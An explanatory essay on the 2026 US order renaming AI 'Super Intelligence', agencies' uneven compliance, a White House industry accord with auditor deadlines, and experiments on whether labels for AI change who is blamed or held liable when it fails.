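This name change is the closest thing in the period to a clean test of whether vocabulary influences regulation, because the president, his general policy and the legal definition all stayed the same. No developer, hospital or doctor gained or lost a duty because of it.

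### The missing legal definition

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislation defining Super Intelligence and possibly changing the current definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, according to *The government stops saying AI* (2026) on Inside the Suits, a website that tracks whether public figures do what they announce. No draft seems to have been announced publicly by 6 December. Kratsios had to send the proposal to the president but did not have to publish it, so he may have met the deadline without anyone outside the White House knowing.

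The definition would matter more than the name because other laws depend on it. Wiley mentions the statutes behind NIST's standards work and federally funded AI research. If Congress kept the current definition under a new name, nobody's duties would change, but if it limited the term to machines that surpass people, some programmes for ordinary AI might need a new legal basis.

Congress may not want to adopt the term "superintelligence" ("SI"). Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from next year Congress would not use "SI" except for models near or beyond superintelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to continue using "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports both responses in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

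### How agencies have complied

The order sets no date for the switch, so an agency with old wording on its website has not necessarily broken any rule. Inside the Suits checked several pages repeatedly. On 2 October, AI.gov, the administration's site for its AI strategy, used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site had become "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". The White House also applied the new name retroactively, referring in a fact sheet to the previous administration's "SI policies", a phrase that nobody in that administration had used. Anyone counting terms in federal documents, as researchers have done with corporate ones, will now have to allow for these changes.

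In October the State Department extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but kept the old term in legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*).

By early December officials were "mostly compliant", in Giella's words, but several departments used both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". The State Department describes Pax Silica, a programme to secure the supply chain for AI, as its main effort on Super Intelligence, then writes "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence in science, and six of the 12 projects it listed from one office have "AI" in their names.

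The order has no stated penalty for an official who uses the wrong term. But Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and he can dismiss many senior officials. This probably encourages compliance more than anything in the text does.

### Companies and the word "superintelligence"

Technology companies used "superintelligence" long before Trump did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with a 2014 book about machines that greatly exceed human abilities. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to work on controlling such machines, and Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the word Trump chose as an existing term of art.

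No document shows that Trump took the term "super intelligence" from a company. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the UN speech he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first option won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives met Trump at the White House just before he signed, but he had announced the name a week earlier. They could have suggested it to him privately before that.

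Companies generally use "superintelligence" for a future system that outperforms people at almost everything, whereas federal agencies must now use it for all AI. After the order, businesses appear to have copied the government. Inside the Suits found that Michael Dell, the head of the computer maker Dell, advertised "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" the next day, and Elon Musk was soon writing "Super Intelligence (fka AI)".

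Trump's complaint about "artificial" resembles Ginni Rometty's in 2017, when IBM was promoting "augmented intelligence". His order describes the technology as able to "amplify human ingenuity", which is IBM's old idea. But "super" suggests a machine that is better than its user, an impression IBM had tried hard to avoid.

### The accord and its December deadlines

On the day of the order, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is legally separate from the order, but the White House presented the two together. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

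Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It includes Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By the following evening, the White House had still not posted the accord's text on its website, so outsiders could not yet check what the companies had promised.

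The promises have since become more specific. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These promises are firmer than most of the 2023 commitments because anyone can ask after the deadline whether a company has hired an auditor. The Trump administration, which dislikes regulation and adopted the term "Super Intelligence", obtained more definite promises than its predecessor, which used "trustworthy". The likelier reason is the intervening three years of more capable models and the incidents that came with them, rather than the change of name.

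The accord adds no fine for a company that misses the date. The government could still pressure it through export controls or federal contracts, as it has done before. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission also helps lead the task force, and his agency would have a fairly simple deception case against a company that claimed to have hired an auditor and had not. A company that hired a lenient auditor would be harder to challenge, and much will depend on the minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027.

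## Experiments on whether wording changes who is blamed

Renaming AI in federal documents did not shift any legal duties, but a name might affect what people think of a system and whom they blame when it fails. Researchers can test this by giving randomly assigned groups short scenarios, called vignettes, that differ only in the system's name. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the name is the likely cause.

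### Ten names for the same technology

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, compared ten terms that earlier researchers had used for decision-making systems, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence". In their first study, 397 people, mostly in Britain, each saw one term and rated it on scales from 1 to 5. "Artificial intelligence" scored higher than "computer program" for being human-like (2.39 against 1.76) and lower for being open to human control (3.52 against 3.91). But the term made no significant difference when people judged whether the system could do 13 tasks better than a person, including evaluating X-rays and MRI scans.

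One of the ten terms, "decision support system", is fairly close to "augmented intelligence" because it also presents the machine as an assistant. Participants rated it slightly harder to control than "artificial intelligence", with a score of 3.37, though the difference could be due to chance. If that kind of name makes people feel in charge, they should have rated it as easier to control.

In the second study, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system assigned him to check part of a machine in a factory, and in the other it evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The term used for the system mattered more when it was evaluating him. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average fairness rating was 3.00 for "artificial intelligence" and 4.05 for "sophisticated statistical model". The average trust ratings were 2.48 and 3.67.

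The gap in fairness is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual answers vary. That is large for a change of name, but it is the gap between the lowest-rated and highest-rated of six terms. When the system only assigned maintenance work, "sophisticated statistical model" got the lowest ratings, and all six fairness averages were between 5.56 and 5.91. The name also had no significant effect on a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just. The task affected ratings much more than the name did. "Artificial intelligence" averaged 5.62 for fairness when it assigned work and 3.00 when it evaluated Chris.

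Langer and colleagues suggest that the EU's guidelines might have attracted less public interest if they had been titled "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Computer Programs". That is plausible, but the researchers measured trust and fairness, not blame, and someone can distrust a system without changing their mind about who should be held responsible for it.

### "Trustworthy" against "reliable"

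In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) tested one of the four terms directly. Their 478 participants read a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", and then three scenarios in which a car's AI chose a route, parked the car or steered around an obstacle. Dorsch and Deroy predicted that people would blame the AI less if it was called trustworthy. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average blame rating was 3.50 for "trustworthy" and 3.52 for "reliable". For accountability, the averages were 3.47 and 3.53. Neither difference was significant.

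People who read about trustworthy AI were more likely to agree that automotive AI technologies "care about our well-being", the sort of confusion that critics of the phrase worry about. However, they had just read a definition under which trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so the definition may have produced the effect, not the word. They also expected the technology to be easier to learn, but that result was only just significant and was one of 13 comparisons, so it could easily be luck.

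The result on blame is weaker evidence against the critics than it appears. Nothing goes wrong in any of the three scenarios, so there is little to blame anyone for. Dorsch and Deroy also asked only about the AI's responsibility, while the critics worry that people will forget the manufacturer. Readers could blame the AI equally under both labels but blame the manufacturer less under one of them.

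Other work on descriptions and labels measures trust rather than blame, with mixed results. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of invented products, one described in human-like language and the other in plain language, and asked them to choose one from each pair. When choosing for themselves, people picked the human-like description 2,544 of 4,985 times (51%), which is not significantly different from half. They favoured it for some products, however, such as personal assistants. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a paper on AI product labels, cites one experiment in which trust labels increased users' trust and another that found no evidence of this.

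None of the experiments described here, including those from 2025 and 2026, tests whether calling a system "augmented", "responsible" or "human-centred" changes who is blamed. Other experiments may have tested this.

### A tool or an agent

The closest test of the idea behind "augmented" concerns art. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave 320 people a story about a picture made with AI. In some versions the picture sold for $400,000, and in others it led to a $400,000 fine for violating copyright law. Half the stories described the software as ImageBrush, a tool that carried out an artist's simple commands. The others described it as SARA, a neural network that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" with minor help from the artist.

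Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the artist, the technologist who created the software, the curator who selected the picture, and the people whose photographs the software used. They also divided the award or fine among the four human parties.

When the story presented the AI as an agent, participants held the artist less responsible and the technologist more responsible. The published test statistics imply shifts of a little under 0.4 standard deviations for each. The responsibility assigned to the AI rose by about 0.3. The shifts were larger for money, at about 0.6 for the artist and 0.5 for the technologist. The description had no significant effect on the responsibility assigned to the curator, and at most a marginal effect for the people who supplied the photographs.

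In the hospital example, the artist corresponds to the radiologist and the technologist to the vendor. The result fits the critics' argument about "augmented", since describing software as a tool left more responsibility with the person using it. It fits less well with the fear that describing software as human-like lets everyone involved escape blame, because the technologist got more blame when the software was described that way.

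But the two stories also differed in what the software did. The artist used ImageBrush to combine the photographs herself, while SARA combined them on its own, so participants may have been responding to who did the work. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of human-like language from the effect of what the software did. The distinction matters for "augmented" too, because it may be reasonable to give the radiologist more of the responsibility if the scan reader really does leave the decision to her.

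### Changing the human's role

Some researchers keep the label the same and change what the people or machines do. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, about harmful mistakes where it was unclear how two teammates shared responsibility. Participants held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The proposed explanation is that people see the human as the one with discretion. The effect resembles Elish's moral crumple zone and does not depend on calling the AI "augmented".

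*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a second experiment that included the developer. How much participants blamed the human and the AI differed significantly between scenarios, but how much they blamed the developer did not. When the AI had little agency, participants blamed the human much more than the AI, and the gap was about the same whether or not the story included a developer. In the art experiment, the developer's share of the blame did change. The stories are too different to show which result would hold for a hospital.

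Studies of mock jurors are closer to a legal decision. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times higher. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. Tobia and colleagues analysed answers from 1,356 American adults, after excluding about a third of those who finished the survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

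*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts instead of juries. The table gives the average ratings.

| Participants | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted non-standard advice | Rejected non-standard advice |
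|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| American adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| American adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The article prints one of the German doctors' averages as 60.07, which must be a misprint for 6.07.)

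In 2020, accepting standard advice raised the rating by 1.14 standard deviations compared with rejecting it, a very large effect. But a doctor who rejected the standard advice also gave an unusual dose, so this comparison mixes the effect of rejecting advice with the effect of the dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. Among the Americans in 2020, the AI's support raised a doctor's rating by about 1.2 points at either dose. By 2023, it raised the rating by only about 0.4 points. Attitudes to AI may have changed in those three years, but the experiments can't establish why the effect shrank.

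In the later study, when the AI recommended the higher dose, accepting or rejecting its advice made little difference to the ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues call them statistically equivalent in all three groups, but their test allowed differences of up to half a standard deviation, a fairly generous margin.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that doctors always take the blame for a machine's mistakes, because following the AI's advice protected the doctor somewhat, even though the advice turned out to be harmful. But the participants rated only the doctor and weren't asked whether the developer or the hospital should pay instead, so the experiments don't show who received the rest of the blame.

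### Radiologists and the order of reading

Bernstein and colleagues studied a situation much like the hospital example. In their experiment, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Each case had five versions, one without AI and four with it.

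AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had detected what she missed. AZmed, which sells radiology AI, says 72.9% of participants judged against her in that situation. Participants judged her less harshly when they were told the AI's error rates. A radiologist may have a good reason to overrule a system that often raises false alarms, but a jury cannot appreciate this without knowing the error rates. The vendor's duty to disclose its product's limits could therefore help her in court as well as in the clinic.

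A follow-up study kept the AI's warning the same and varied how the radiologist worked. Penn State reports that the research team, which also included people from Brown and Seton Hall University's law school, published it in March 2026. In the scenario, summarised in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient received a drug that worsened the bleeding and suffered irreversible injury.

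The experiment covered in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* split nearly 300 mock jurors into two groups. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% of jurors found that she had failed in her duty of care. When she read it first without the AI and then again with it, 53% did. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be between 11 and 33 percentage points.

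The second reading made the radiologist look more careful, but the patient suffered the same injury. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading to reduce its legal risk without catching any more bleeds. An experiment with mock jurors cannot show whether double reading also helps patients.

### From a vignette to a statute

Jurors assign blame as part of their job, so if wording affects their judgments, it could change who pays a patient even if the law stays the same. However, real jurors hear competing experts, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with one another, and many malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury.

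Legislators, by contrast, have to decide which organisations must test a system, keep records or pay fines, usually before any particular accident has happened. They also have advisers and hear from several sides. Langer and colleagues expect a name to matter less when people know more about the system, which suggests that it would affect a well-briefed legislator less than it would affect someone reading a few sentences online.

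A short experiment could underestimate the effect of a word, because participants may see it for only a few minutes while a lobbying campaign can repeat it for years. Companies also propose amendments, meet with officials and warn of lost investment, and an experiment that tests only the word cannot measure the effect of these other tactics.

Even a real effect on blame may be too small to change a law. In the art experiment, the blame placed on the technologist shifted by about 0.35 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had read about SARA would hold the technologist more responsible about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect. A shift of that size could decide a close vote. It would not have changed the lopsided vote on Colorado's new AI law, though it might have mattered in the earlier negotiations.

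A better experiment would describe the same missed tumour to every participant but call the system that read the scan "augmented intelligence" for some, "trustworthy AI" for others and "software" for the rest. Participants would divide the patient's damages among the laboratory, the vendor, the hospital and the radiologist. Researchers could then ask legislative staff to choose between draft clauses that place a duty on different parties, again changing only the name of the technology. To reliably detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, they would need roughly 1,600 people for each name, which is feasible with the public but probably not with legislative staff.
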